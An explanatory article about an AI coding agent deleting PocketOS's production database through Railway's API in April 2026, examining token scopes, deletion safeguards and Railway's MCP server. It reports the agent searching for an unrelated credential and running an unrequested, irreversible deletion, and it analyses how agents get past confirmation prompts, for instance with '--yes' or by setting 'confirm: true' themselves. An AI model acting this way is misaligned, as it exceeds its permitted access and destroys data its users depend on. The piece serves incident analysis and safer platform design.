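# Railway's API and backups in the PocketOS database deletion

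## Railway, PocketOS and the deletion of 24 April 2026

On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. A production database is the live one that customers use. The agent deleted it with one request to Railway, the company that hosted it, and the backups that PocketOS could see in its Railway account disappeared at the same time. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on the social network X. By 30 April the post had more than 6.8 million views, according to the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). By then Railway had restored the data and changed how its deletions work.

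The agent could delete the database only because Railway's systems accepted and carried out its request. Whether the data could then be recovered depended on how Railway stored its backups. Much of the attention, however, went to the agent and its written "confession".

### The two companies

Railway builds developers' code or packaged applications, runs them on its own machines and connects them to other services they need, such as databases, so that developers have no servers to manage. Jake Cooper founded the company and runs it. In *Railway raises $100M Series B to unburden the builders*, Cooper announced a $100 million investment and cited two million users and tens of thousands of companies, from family businesses to members of the Fortune 500. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the funding on 22 January, three months before the deletion.

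Cooper addressed that announcement to "you, or your agents". Railway had been courting people who build software by instructing an AI agent to write the code. It offered them an MCP server, a service that gives agents a fixed set of tools for managing a Railway project. Crane notes with some bitterness that the company was promoting the server on X the day before he lost his data. Railway therefore already expected and wanted agents to issue commands to its platform.

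PocketOS sells software to rental businesses, mostly car rental companies, which use it for reservations, payments, customer records and keeping track of vehicles. Its listing on the software directory SourceForge also includes insurance checks, renter verification, and separate modules for membership clubs and vehicle auctions. Some customers had subscribed for five years and, in Crane's words, "literally cannot operate their businesses without us".

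### How Railway organises data and commands

A Railway customer groups work into projects. A project contains services, each of which runs one program, such as a web server or a database. A volume is a persistent disk that Railway attaches to a service. Railway's *Using Volumes* explains that the customer chooses a directory for the volume, and the service then reads and writes that directory like any other folder. A database on Railway keeps its files on a volume, so deleting the volume deletes the records even if the database program remains.

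An environment is a separate copy of a project's services. Every project starts with one environment, called production, and developers often add another, called staging, to test changes before releasing them to customers. Environments are meant to be isolated from each other, and Railway's *Environments* says developers can change a service in one without affecting the others.

Programs send instructions to Railway through its API, or application programming interface. The API uses a convention called GraphQL, in which a program sends a short piece of text to one fixed web address. A query reads data, and a mutation changes it; Railway's *Introduction to GraphQL* gives creating a project as its example of a mutation. The mutation relevant to this incident, volumeDelete, deletes a volume, given the volume's identifier. According to Railway's *Public API*, the dashboard, the website where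 customers manage their projects by clicking, runs on the same API. A program, however, can use the API with nobody watching.

An API token is a secret string that a program sends with its requests in place of a username and password. Any person or program that has the token can do whatever it permits. Railway issues account tokens, which give access to everything the user can access; workspace tokens, which are limited to one workspace; and project tokens, which are limited to one environment of one project.

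A volume backup is a snapshot of a volume. According to Railway's *Backups*, customers can take backups manually or schedule them daily, weekly or monthly, and can later restore the volume from one.

### The deletion

PocketOS was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent that can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. The agent's decisions came from Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model made by Anthropic, which Crane calls the company's flagship. (Leib describes Cursor as Railway's editor. It is another company's product.)

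Crane is the only source for what happened before the agent contacted Railway. He writes that the agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a password or key was not the one the system expected. He does not say what the task was or which credential failed. By his account, nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it tried to get past the mismatch by removing a volume on Railway.

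It needed a token to do this, so it searched for one and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane says PocketOS had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that lead to a customer's services, through Railway's command-line tool, and that he did not know it could also delete a volume.

The agent next ran curl, a standard program for sending web requests. It addressed the request to Railway's API, attached the token and sent a single instruction, which Crane reproduces with the identifier cut short:

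`mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`

The volume held PocketOS's production data. Crane puts the time at nine seconds but does not explain what he timed or how. Nearly every later retelling repeats the figure.

Railway published its account on its blog on 28 April. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who works in developer relations at the company, confirms that the agent found a Railway token stored on the user's machine and used it to call volumeDelete on a production volume. He writes that the request was properly authenticated and that Railway's API "ran the deletion immediately, with no way to undo it". He does not say how long this took. Cooper gave ABC News a similar account, describing a "rogue customer AI" that held a token with full permissions.

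Crane says he alerted Cooper and a colleague publicly on X within ten minutes. He quotes Cooper as replying, "Oh my. That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Evals are automated tests of how an AI system behaves, so Cooper may at first have thought one of Railway's own agent tools was to blame. This is a guess, but it would fit his reply, since such tests could hardly have caught an outside agent sending a request straight to the API.

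The next morning, a Saturday, people were arriving at rental counters to collect cars, and the staff had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

### How much weight the accounts can bear

Crane wrote his post a little more than thirty hours after the deletion, when his data was still missing and he had already contacted a lawyer. He had reason to be angry and to blame others, and the post is an argument as well as a report. It includes the command and the agent's later explanation, but no record of the session in between. The credential mismatch, the search for a token and the unrelated file all depend on his account.

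Abdelwahab's confirmation is more limited than it might seem. He copies the command from Crane's post, including the shortened identifier. Railway itself could see only that a request arrived with a valid token and that the deletion followed. It could not see into PocketOS's computers, so Abdelwahab is most likely repeating what Crane had told the company or the public when he writes that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database", or that the token was stored on a disk. He also had a product to defend, and much of his post recommends Railway's own tools for agents.

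The most reliable evidence in either account is probably what each man admits against his own interest. Crane admits that a working token was in a file where an agent could find it. Abdelwahab admits that the API had no way to undo a deletion, although the dashboard did, and that Railway's process for creating tokens steered people towards more access than they needed.

Crane is less reliable on how Railway works than on what happened to him. He writes that nobody can limit a Railway token by environment and that "every token is effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab points out that project tokens limited to one environment did exist. Crane also treats three months of reservations as gone, but Railway recovered them. He complains that Cooper had not responded publicly, although several paragraphs earlier he quotes Cooper's reply to his public message. These problems cast little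 doubt on his account of the deletion itself, which Railway supports on the main points, but each of his statements about tokens and backups needs checking against Railway's documents.

The agent's own explanation is even weaker evidence. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking, had not read Railway's documentation, and had run a destructive command that nobody requested. Crane presents this as "the agent on the record, in writing", but a language model composes such an answer after the event, from the text available to it and in response to the question. One would expect a fluent admission of guilt in reply to that question, whether or not it describes what produced the earlier command. Futurism made a similar point, calling Crane's post not wholly reliable because it relies so heavily on the AI's self-diagnosis.

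In its answer, the agent quotes a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" without an explicit request from the user. Git tracks versions of code, and the command that deleted the volume did not involve it. The agent extended the rule to databases only when it was explaining itself. Perhaps it should have done so before the deletion, but its answer cannot establish that it knew of a rule against deleting volumes and broke it.

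The agent also wrote that it had assumed it was deleting a staging volume and that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether the volume's identifier was "shared across environments". Whether it was shared is hard to establish. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, as it stood on 14 April 2026, distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume in a particular environment. The agent's command named a volume but no environment. If staging and production were two instances of one volume, a request meant for staging could have deleted the production data too. But *Isolate Staging from Production for Compliance*, a guide Railway had online in August, says that a duplicated environment gets database services "with their own volumes and data". That description makes it more likely that the agent had the identifier of the wrong volume.

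Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says whether the identifier was shared or the agent used the wrong one. Railway would be at fault for a shared identifier, whereas using the wrong one would be the agent's mistake.

### What the deletion leaves Railway to explain

Whatever led the agent to send the request, both the request and its token were valid, so the API carried it out immediately. A customer who deleted the same volume through the dashboard would have had 48 hours to cancel the deletion. Why did the API not allow the same delay? And if Railway already issued tokens limited to a single environment, how could a token that PocketOS wanted for managing web addresses reach its production database?

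Crane and Railway contradict each other about the backups. Crane believed that Railway stored them inside the volume, so that deleting it would destroy them too. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps further copies offsite. Cooper says his team restored the data within 30 minutes of his contacting Crane. It is unclear where PocketOS's backups were, what Railway restored the data from, and why, if recovery could be that quick, the company could not tell Crane more than thirty hours after the deletion whether it was possible at all.

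## How one API call could delete a volume at once

To delete PocketOS's database, the agent needed only a token that Railway's API would accept and the identifier of a volume that the token could access.

### What the request contained

The request carried the token in a header, a line of information sent with a web request, after the word "Bearer". Its body contained the mutation, volumeDelete. Glama's *volume delete*, which reproduces another developer's code for operating Railway, lists one required input for the mutation, a text string called volumeId, and one output, either true or false.

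Railway's server first checked the token. A valid token does not permit every action. In September 2026, 0xsikipon reported in *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes* that project tokens could delete a volume, but that Railway returned "Not Authorized" when a customer used one to rename a volume.

PocketOS's token passed the check, and the server deleted the volume immediately. Neither Crane nor Railway has published the reply the agent received. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon called the same mutation in August and got the reply `{"volumeDelete": true}`, which did not include the volume's name, the service that used it or its environment. If the agent got the same reply, it would not have shown that the call had deleted production data.

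The deletion request doesn't specify an environment, which is odd because Railway's mutations for some less drastic actions do. In version 4.27.6 of Railway's command-line tool, whose source code is public, the mutations that attach a volume to a service, detach it or change its directory all send an environment's identifier along with the volume's. The mutations that delete or rename a volume don't send an environment's identifier. A name presumably applies to the volume in every environment, and Railway seems to have treated deletion the same way.

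Crane also says the API didn't require a typed confirmation before deletion, warn that a service was using the volume, or limit how fast a caller could send destructive requests. He is right about all three, although a rate limit wouldn't have prevented this deletion because it took only one request.

Ten days before the incident, Railway's guide to managing volumes through the API already warned developers that the call would "permanently delete the volume and all its data". A program that composes the request without opening the guide would not see this warning, and the API did not repeat it when the request arrived.

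### The same mistake on 13 April

Another customer had lost production data through this mutation eleven days before PocketOS did. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a PostgreSQL database service that would not start because two volumes were attached at the same directory. The customer, antjanlaban, tried to fix this by deleting one of the volumes with volumeDelete at about 20:40 UTC on 13 April 2026, but deleted the wrong one.

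antjanlaban asked whether Railway could recover the data, adding that even a snapshot or backup from Railway's own infrastructure would be enough. An employee with the username sam-a replied that the mutation "performs an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period" and quoted the warning from the API guide. The 48-hour recovery window, sam-a explained, covered only deletions made in the dashboard. In those cases Railway put the volume in a queue for deletion and emailed the customer a link to restore it. The API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately".

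The reply opened with "Unfortunately" but did not otherwise address the question about infrastructure backups. Nobody posted again, and about a month later Railway's bot marked the thread as solved for inactivity. antjanlaban had also opened a duplicate thread, *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), and marked it solved without explanation. This might mean that the data came back, but sam-a had just asked for no duplicates, which could also explain it. The public threads do not show whether Railway recovered the data.

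antjanlaban writes "I deleted" and mentions no AI agent, so a person trying to repair a broken service could apparently make much the same mistake as the PocketOS agent. The case also shows that Railway's support staff knew about the gap before the PocketOS deletion. sam-a explained it accurately and specifically, and presented the immediate deletion as how the API worked rather than as a fault that Railway meant to correct.

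### Three routes to the same deletion

In April 2026, Railway customers could delete a volume through the dashboard, the command-line tool or a direct API request, and the protection depended on which method they used.

| Route | Check before deletion | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | Confirmation on screen | 48 hours |
| Command-line tool | Confirmation, and a two-factor code if the user had enabled one | None, judging by the tool's source code |
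| Direct API request | None beyond the token | None |

Railway's dashboard already delayed volume deletion at least six months before the PocketOS incident. In a thread from about October 2025, *Volume limit applied on &lt;10 volumes*, ddsna complained of being unable to create volumes after removing some. The removed volumes still counted towards a limit of ten because Railway kept them for 48 hours. Another participant called this "the new behavior" and pointed out that the customer could restore the volumes during that time. ddsna wanted to make the deletion final at once but could not find a way to do so.

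The command-line tool worked differently. Version 4.27.6 came out before version 4.32.0, which NewReleases' *github railwayapp/cli v4.32.0* dates to 18 March 2026, so developers could have been using it, or something close to it, at the time of the incident. When someone enters the command to delete a volume, the tool:

1. looks for the volume in the environment that the user has selected;
2. displays the volume's name and asks "Are you sure", with "no" as the default answer;
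3. checks with Railway's server whether the user has turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a short-lived code, usually from a phone, in addition to the normal login;
4. if so, prompts for the code, sends it to the server for checking and stops if it is wrong;
5. sends volumeDelete, with the volume's identifier and nothing else.

The last step is the mutation that the agent sent. Railway's code for a later version, 4.42.1, goes through the same sequence.

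A user can also skip the question by adding `--yes` to the command. Scripts need this option because nobody is there to answer. If a script omits it, the tool stops with an error message that ends "Use --yes to skip confirmation". The message helps developers, but it also gives an agent instructions for bypassing the check.

The two-factor code is harder to get past. `--yes` does not remove it, and a script has to supply a current code through a separate option, so an agent without access to the user's phone would probably have to stop and ask for one. Of the checks on these three routes, this one was the most likely to hold up an agent, provided that the user had turned it on and the agent used the tool. Crane does not mention whether PocketOS had it on, but it made no difference because the agent never ran the tool's delete command.

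### Why checks in the tool did not bind the agent

A client is a program that sends requests, and a server is the computer that receives them and carries them out. Railway's command-line tool is a client. Its "Are you sure?" prompt runs on the user's own machine without involving the server, and if the user answers "no", the tool sends nothing. If a request does reach the server, the request doesn't show whether a person considered the question, a script skipped it, or there was no question at all.

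Anyone with a token can therefore avoid the checks by writing the request themselves. This takes no special skill or access, because Railway documents its API so that developers can write their own clients. The agent used curl, which sends whatever text it is given. The confirmation and the two-factor check were in a different program, so the agent did not have to get past them.

Railway's server verifies the two-factor code, but the tool sends the code in one request and the deletion in another, and the deletion request carries no evidence that the first took place. A server could keep a record of who had entered a code and refuse deletions from anyone who had not, but nothing suggests that Railway's did. In *Changelog #0273*, from January 2026, Railway announced that a workspace could require two-factor authentication for all its members, and added that "API tokens remain unaffected" to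 reassure customers whose scripts relied on tokens.

The agent also missed a less obvious check, the tool's search for the volume in the selected environment. In version 4.42.1, and probably in the earlier one, the tool reports an error and sends no request if the identifier does not belong to a volume there. The agent later wrote that it believed it was working in staging. If it had used the tool with staging selected and given the production volume's identifier, the tool would not have found the volume, unless the two environments shared it. The tool kept the environments separate only through this search, because the request it sent after finding a volume did not include the environment.

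Cody De Arkland, who works at Railway, wrote on the company's blog in June 2026 that much of the tool "was originally shaped around a human at a terminal answering interactive prompts". Railway has since added checks aimed at agents. According to its documentation as of December 2026, the command that deletes a single file from a volume is blocked if an AI agent runs it. The documentation doesn't mention a similar block on deleting the whole volume. A block built into the tool also affects only agents that use the tool.

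This arrangement is common outside Railway. For example, DigitalOcean's *How to Detach and Delete Volumes* tells customers to type a volume's name before deleting it in the control panel, but its example programs supply only an identifier. In the Hacker News discussion of Crane's post, a reader called ad_hockey found his complaint about the missing confirmation a bit odd: "It's an API. Where would you type DELETE to confirm?" ad_hockey argued that such a check belongs in the client. That is a fair description of normal practice, but in this case the agent chose the client. A protection that has to work with any client must be on the server. Railway's server already had one in the 48-hour delay, but Railway did not apply it to volumeDelete.

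### What Railway said about the gap

Cooper told The Register, a technology news site, that delayed deletion existed in the dashboard and the command-line tool. If so, the direct API request was the only unprotected route, and the agent happened to find it. But the command-line tool's source code suggests that the tool did not delay deletion either. Version 4.27.6 has no delay, no command for restoring a volume, and no place in its list of volumes to show that one is awaiting deletion. It deletes volumes with the same mutation that sam-a described on 13 April as immediate and permanent.

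Two people answering for Railway also described the delay as limited to the dashboard. One was sam-a. The other, whom sungkhum thanked as Brody, replied to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread that a worried customer opened after reading Crane's post. Brody wrote that "all volume deletes via the dashboard" had a grace period but that the mutation in this incident did not. Brody did not mention the command-line tool.

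Cooper could still be right if Railway's server recognised requests from the tool and delayed only those, but nobody at Railway has described this. He may have been thinking of the tool after Railway changed volumeDelete. The code for version 5.1.0 of the tool, which was available by June, lists a "Deletes on" date for volumes awaiting deletion. However, its delete command still sends only the volume's identifier, which suggests that the delay came from the server and that the tool itself had no delay in April. Cooper was therefore most likely wrong about the tool before the incident, and a developer who ran the delete command in April and answered "yes" would have lost the volume immediately.

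Abdelwahab instead writes that Railway had already built many protections and that the agent "skipped past them by going directly to that legacy endpoint". "Legacy" usually describes an old system that a company keeps running for existing users while directing new ones elsewhere. An endpoint is, strictly, an address that accepts requests, but a GraphQL API uses one address for everything, so he presumably means the volumeDelete mutation.

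An engineer at Railway could reasonably call volumeDelete the legacy path, because by October 2025 the dashboard was using a newer way of deleting volumes, while volumeDelete kept the older behaviour. But Railway's customers had no reason to think of it that way. The API guide presented volumeDelete as the ordinary way to delete a volume, and neither labelled it as outdated nor mentioned a newer alternative. In replying to antjanlaban, sam-a did not call the mutation old or recommend another. Railway's own command-line tool used it before and after the incident.

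The agent used the documented endpoint, though the word also suggests that it found a forgotten one. The outdated part was how Railway's server handled the request, and only Railway could change that.

### Railway's reason for the design

Abdelwahab says Railway's API deleted volumes immediately because people had written scripts that depended on it running commands without delay. The API had always followed the rule "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs", and deployment scripts and continuous integration (CI) pipelines, which automatically test each change to a program, relied on it. A pipeline might create a temporary database, run tests against it and delete it several times an hour. It would stall if a person had to approve each deletion.

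This is a good reason not to ask for confirmation during an API call, but a much weaker reason to delete the data immediately. With a delayed deletion, a script can send the same request, get the same "true" and continue without waiting, while the server keeps the data for two days in case someone wants it back. Within days of the incident, Railway gave volumeDelete the same delay as the dashboard without requiring a different request.

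Delaying deletion has drawbacks. ddsna found that volumes awaiting deletion used up the customer's allowance, and a pipeline that created and deleted volumes all day would have reached the limit much faster. Railway treated this as a fault in how it counted volumes and fixed it. Storing the data also costs money, though dabinat, another Hacker News reader, considered the amount tiny for a delay of a few hours. And some customers want their data to be truly erased. One reader recalled companies that merely hid his personal data after he had asked them to erase it under European privacy law. None of these drawbacks seems large enough to justify leaving production databases without the protection that Railway already gave to anyone who deleted a volume by clicking a button.

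### Could a confirmation step have stopped the agent?

Crane wants more than a delay. He argues that destructive operations should require "confirmation that cannot be auto-completed by an agent", such as typing the volume's name, approval through a separate channel, a text message or an email. A Hacker News user called jeremyccrane, presumably Crane himself, wrote more broadly, "All destructive actions require human intervention."

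His first example, typing the volume's name, fails his own test because an agent can get the name from the API, which has a query that lists every volume in a project, and copy it into the next request. Typing the name slows down a person, who may then notice that it is the wrong one. Even for people, though, the name may not help much. The volume that antjanlaban deleted by mistake was called postgres-volume-vnwG, which doesn't identify it as production.

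Splitting the deletion into two requests has the same weakness. Railway already does this elsewhere in its API, where a caller can prepare a set of changes and then send a second mutation to apply them. In mid-2026 a customer called aharrell, who was trying to remove a volume that way, learned from Railway's automated support that the removal would stay queued until aharrell sent the second mutation. aharrell then had to ask how to call a mutation. A coding agent would not have that difficulty. The Hacker News reader whartung wrote that the agent "would have looked up what it needed to do, and done that instead". whartung and another reader, andy81, concluded that the fix was to restrict what the token could do.

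Critics of an extra confirmation step are probably too quick to dismiss it, because it can inform the caller as well as slow it down. A reader called falcor84 described building APIs that respond to a dangerous request by listing what it would delete, without changing anything, and returning a random code that approves only that change. If the affected resources change in the meantime, the caller has to ask again. An agent could send the code back without pausing. But if the agent believed it was deleting a staging volume, a reply that listed a production database would at least have contradicted that belief. We can't know whether it would have stopped, and another reader, merelysounds, thought it might just focus on completing the extra step.

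Crane's other examples, text messages and email, are stronger because they reach a person outside the API, so the token alone cannot complete the deletion. They work only while the agent cannot read the messages. Many people now let agents handle their email, and gizmondo, also on Hacker News, predicted that users who tired of the approvals would give their agents a way to impersonate them.

Requiring a person's approval for every deletion would break the scripts that Railway wanted to protect. Someone1234 pointed out that deletion calls are of little use in an API if no program can delete anything with them. A narrower rule seems workable. Railway could require approval only for volumes that the customer had marked as important, and let pipelines delete their temporary volumes freely. Someone1234 suggested something similar, along with a cooling-off period and finer-grained permissions.

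The delay would probably have been enough for PocketOS. Crane knew about the deletion within ten minutes, and if the volume had been deleted through the dashboard, he would have had almost two days to reverse it. His customers might have had a short interruption while he restored the volume. But a delay only helps if someone notices the deletion in time, whereas requiring approval prevents it. If a volume were deleted on a Friday afternoon at a company that closes for the weekend, the 48 hours would run out on Sunday, before anyone came back to work.

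## What the token was allowed to do

If the token had been unable to delete volumes, Railway's server would have refused the agent's request, and PocketOS would not have needed a delay or an approval step. Railway offered narrower tokens than the one PocketOS had, but customers could limit only where those tokens worked, not what they could do there. Even the narrowest token suited to managing PocketOS's domains could probably also have deleted its production database.

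### Railway's four kinds of credential

A credential is whatever a program presents to show that it may act for someone.

| Credential | What it reaches | How a customer gets one |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can access, in every workspace | In account settings, with no workspace selected |
| Workspace token | Every project in one workspace | In account settings, with that workspace selected |
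| Project token | One environment of one project | In that project's settings |
| OAuth token | The workspaces or projects that the user picks | By approving an application's request in the browser |

Customers create account, workspace and project tokens themselves and copy them to wherever a program needs them. Railway's *Public API Reference* described all three in January 2026 but called workspace tokens "team tokens".

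OAuth is a common standard for giving an application access to an account without handing over a password or an API token. Railway opened its OAuth service to outside developers in January 2026 as Login with Railway. A developer registers an application and sends the user to a Railway page that lists the access it requests. If the user approves, the application receives an access token that, according to Railway's guide for automated clients, expires after an hour. The application can also request a refresh token, which lets it get new access tokens without asking the user again.

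A credential can be limited in where it works, such as a single workspace or environment, and in what it can do, such as reading data but not changing it. When customers create an API token, Railway lets them choose only where it works. OAuth tokens also have an access level. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* lists viewer, member and admin levels, matching the roles people can have in a workspace or project. If an application requests a higher level than the approving user's role, the token gets the level of that role.

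Railway's server could already refuse a deletion if an OAuth token lacked admin access. In about March 2026, brezzy1337 complained in *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability* that a token could create services but not delete them. The Railway employee sam-a replied that it must be an OAuth token, which needed admin access to delete anything, and that "Personal API tokens bypass that check entirely". brezzy1337 agreed that the code was probably picking up the wrong token. The admin access check was close to the protection that PocketOS lacked a month later.

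### Would a narrower token have saved the database?

Crane made the token to manage custom domains and calls it a "CLI token", which is not one of Railway's token types. Abdelwahab says it had account scope, "the maximum access possible", and Railway could check this in its own records. The agent's command is also consistent with account scope. It sent the token after the word "Bearer", but in Railway's documentation from both before and after the incident, project tokens use a different header, so this was probably not a project token.

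A workspace token would have made no difference if PocketOS kept its staging and production environments in one workspace, as a small company probably would.

Railway's documentation says a project token works only for requests to its own environment, so a token for staging should not have allowed the deletion. The volumeDelete request doesn't name an environment, so the server would have had to look up where the volume belonged. If the volume belonged only to production, the server should have refused the request. If staging and production shared the volume, the result is harder to predict, and neither Crane nor Railway has reported testing this case.

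PocketOS probably couldn't have used a staging token to manage custom domains. Those domains take customers to the live service, so managing them would normally require access to production. The narrowest suitable token would then have been a project token for production, where the database also was. 0xsikipon later found that project tokens can delete volumes. The agent would have had to send the token in a different header, but that is a small change for a coding agent.

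A project token would still have protected PocketOS's other projects and environments. If the company had kept its database in a separate project from the services that used the domains, the token could have protected the database too. Neither Crane nor Railway describes how PocketOS had arranged its projects.

PocketOS needed a token that could change domains but not delete volumes, and Railway offered no such option when users created API tokens. There were two possible workarounds.

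PocketOS could have tried to limit the token by inviting a second user with fewer permissions and creating the token from that account. In about August 2025, mariocodesforfun asked in *API Token Read Only Access* whether Railway offered read-only access, and was told that a token should inherit its user's role in the workspace, such as "deployer". This workaround would have worked only if some role allowed domain changes but not volume deletion. It would not have worked with a workspace token, which is tied to the workspace rather than to a person.

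The other was an OAuth token with member access, if members could change domains and the rule sam-a described for deleting services also covered volumes. But PocketOS would have had to register an application and approve it in a browser just to manage its own domains. Railway designed OAuth for applications that act for other people, and few small companies would set it up for an occasional command.

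### Was every token "effectively root"?

Crane was right about his token. An account token belonging to a workspace owner can do anything the owner can do through the API, whatever the token was created for. He was also largely right that customers could not limit tokens by operation. Scytale, whose software collects audit evidence, still told its customers in September 2026 that Railway tokens "have no permission scopes" and have the same access as the user who created them.

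Railway's earlier documentation of project tokens shows that he was wrong to extend this to every token. Roles also limited what some tokens could do, although he wrote that the API had no role-based access control, meaning permissions that depend on a person's role. The reply to mariocodesforfun described tokens that followed their user's role, and Railway's *Changelog #0263* (November 2025) said the company was expanding role-based controls and asked customers which ones mattered most. However, a company owner who creates a token normally has the highest role.

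Abdelwahab's answer that "the right scope existed" is true of where a token could be used but misleading about what it could be allowed to do. PocketOS could have chosen a token with less access, but not one limited to managing domains.

He is more convincing when he blames the process for creating tokens. The token page in account settings had a Workspace menu, and leaving it blank produced an account token, which had the widest access. Someone could easily think that leaving it blank granted access to no workspace. Project tokens, the narrowest type, were in each project's settings, so a customer who started in account settings might never see them.

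Another customer, jjao, had run into this a few months earlier, in about January 2026. jjao reported in *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working* that the command-line tool rejected a token for creating an environment. Brody, who also answered for Railway in sungkhum's thread, explained that the task needed an account token and that jjao had made a workspace token. jjao had not known that the account page produced both kinds, and called leaving the menu blank "slightly unintuitive".

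The exchange also weakens the idea that PocketOS simply chose its token carelessly. A customer using the same tool had picked the narrower token, found that it failed, and been advised to use the broadest one. Creating an environment is a different task from changing a domain, and Crane does not say whether he tried a narrower token. But someone who wanted a token that worked reliably with the tool had a reason to choose an account token.

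Railway knew that customers found this difficult. When it launched Login with Railway in January, it wrote that until then, users connecting an outside service had to create a token with the right scope, copy it across and "hope they didn't mess up the permissions" (Railway, 2026).

Crane says the token-creation process gave him no warning that the token could delete volumes. The *Public API Reference* said that a token not tied to a team would have access to all the user's resources, and told customers not to share it. A careful reader could have worked out the risk from this, but it is easy to miss while creating a token on another page. Nor does "access to all your resources" make it obvious that a token made for web addresses can erase a database.

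### Years of requests for safer tokens

Crane writes that Railway's customers had been asking for scoped tokens "for years", and the company's public forum supports his claim. In about 2022, an anonymous customer pointed out in *Add expiration for tokens* that tokens for the command-line tool never expired, and asked for lifetimes of one to 180 days. Railway replied that it would have "an improved token management system" alongside its API, and marked the request as planned. The request was still marked as planned in May 2026.

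Some customers wanted broader access. In *Create API Tokens for Team*, another anonymous customer asked for team-owned tokens, partly so that colleagues could see when someone had created one. A reply pointed to a separate request for tokens that worked in all environments. A token limited to one environment can be a nuisance for a company that automates work across staging and production, and Railway had to serve these customers too.

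Requests to limit what a token could do were more specific. In about May 2025, bfkazmierczak asked in *Feature Request* for tokens that could not perform destructive actions or that worked only on particular resources, to reduce the damage if somebody stole one. Nobody had replied by March 2026. In mariocodesforfun's thread, another customer, bryaneaton13, asked in about January 2026 for a read-only token to give "a little more peace of mind" when using the command-line tool with AI agents. brezzy1337 suggested read-only tokens, create-only tokens and lists of permitted mutations, but sam-a dealt with the error message and did not respond to the suggestion.

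By the time of the incident, customers had asked for limits on what a token could do and had described the risk from agents. Their requests don't show that Railway foresaw this particular deletion.

### How the MCP server gave agents access

Crane also criticized Railway's MCP server, at mcp.railway.com, writing that Railway built it on "the same authorization model" that had just led to the loss of his data. Railway's changelog lists the server under 17 April, six days before the promotion on X that he complained about.

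As Railway launched it, the server worked as follows:

1. An editor such as Cursor contacts the server without a token. The server refuses the request and tells the editor where the user can log in.
2. A browser window opens, and the user chooses which workspaces and projects the editor may access.
3. The editor receives a short-lived OAuth token, which it attaches to each later request.
4. The agent calls one of the server's tools, and Railway checks the user's permissions before carrying out the action.

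De Arkland's *Better Rails for Agents* gives Crane's charge some support. He says the server is part of Railway's main system and identifies users with the same code as every other request: "One auth system. One permission model." But that system already treated OAuth tokens differently from API tokens. An MCP user's token required approval on a consent screen, came with a choice of projects and soon expired, while PocketOS's account token had none of these safeguards.

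The MCP server also offered far fewer actions than the API. De Arkland lists seven tools, which identify the user, list projects, create projects, list services, redeploy a service, apply waiting changes, and pass a request to Railway's AI agent. These tools call Railway's internal functions directly. An agent with only these tools could not have written its own volumeDelete request, as the PocketOS agent did. Railway's login service also marks each token as intended for the MCP server, which should prevent an agent from using it with the ordinary API, as long as the API checks the mark.

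In one respect, though, the MCP server gave agents more access than a project token, the only credential Railway had designed to confine access to one environment. Users could choose which projects an agent could access but not which environments, so an agent working on staging could also access production if both were in the same project. Railway didn't accept project tokens on the MCP server because it wanted to link every action to a user for billing and audit records.

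### Could an agent using it "go rogue"?

Abdelwahab writes that, because the tools are predefined, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue." None of the seven tools deletes a volume directly. But one of them, railway-agent, passes an instruction in ordinary language to Railway's agent, which Railway describes as having "a much broader set of tools internally". Abdelwahab says Railway's agent stages destructive operations, preparing them for a user to review before they take effect. Another MCP tool, accept-deploy, applies staged changes.

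An agent might therefore be able to ask Railway's agent to stage the removal of a volume and then apply the staged change itself. Railway allows customers to stage a volume's removal through its API, as aharrell was trying to do, but has not said whether its agent can do the same. Nobody has publicly demonstrated this route. If it works, the remaining check is a request for the user's approval. Railway marks both tools as destructive, but whether that request appears depends on the user's editor, and the user may have set it to approve everything.

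An MCP server also does not stop an agent from doing other things on the same computer. PocketOS's agent searched through files and ran curl. Even if it had been connected to mcp.railway.com, it could still have found the account token in the file and sent the same command. A fixed list of tools protects a customer only if the agent cannot find a more powerful credential elsewhere.

"Go rogue" is vague, and Abdelwahab may have meant only that the tools themselves could not delete a volume, which was true of the direct tools. But the statement was too strong as a general assurance. Railway is more cautious in its current MCP documentation, where it tells customers to review destructive actions before approving them and to avoid using the server with critical environments where possible.

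### The MCP server after the incident

In September 2026, Railway changed the default way to connect an agent. The command `railway mcp` now forwards the agent's requests to Railway's hosted server using the user's existing command-line login (Railway, *Changelog #0306*, 2026). That login has used OAuth since at least April (Railway, *Changelog #0284*, 2026), but connecting an editor this way involves no separate approval. Railway's documentation describes choosing workspaces and projects only for editors that connect through OAuth directly, so the default connection can probably reach everything the user can.

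It also depends on a login session stored on the user's computer. Railway says the editor's configuration contains no long-lived credential, which is an improvement on pasting a token into a file. But Abdelwahab's description of agents managing projects "without any tokens on disk" no longer fits the default setup.

The number of tools has also grown. De Arkland argued in the spring for keeping the list short, because an agent has to read every tool's description and chooses less reliably from a long list. By December the hosted server had about 60 tools. Railway's *Changelog #0319* (2026), dated 4 December, announced that 23 database tools were now available to all users, including tools for deleting a backup and restoring a database to an earlier time. The server still had no tool for deleting a volume directly.

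Railway also maintains a separate MCP server that runs on the customer's own computer and does have a tool for deleting volumes, `remove_volume`. Railway said in 2025 that the server's experimental predecessor did not "include destructive actions by design". The current version shows a preview and deletes the volume only if the caller repeats the request with `confirm: true`. An agent can set that value itself, so this step does not guarantee that a person has approved the deletion.

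### API tokens in December 2026

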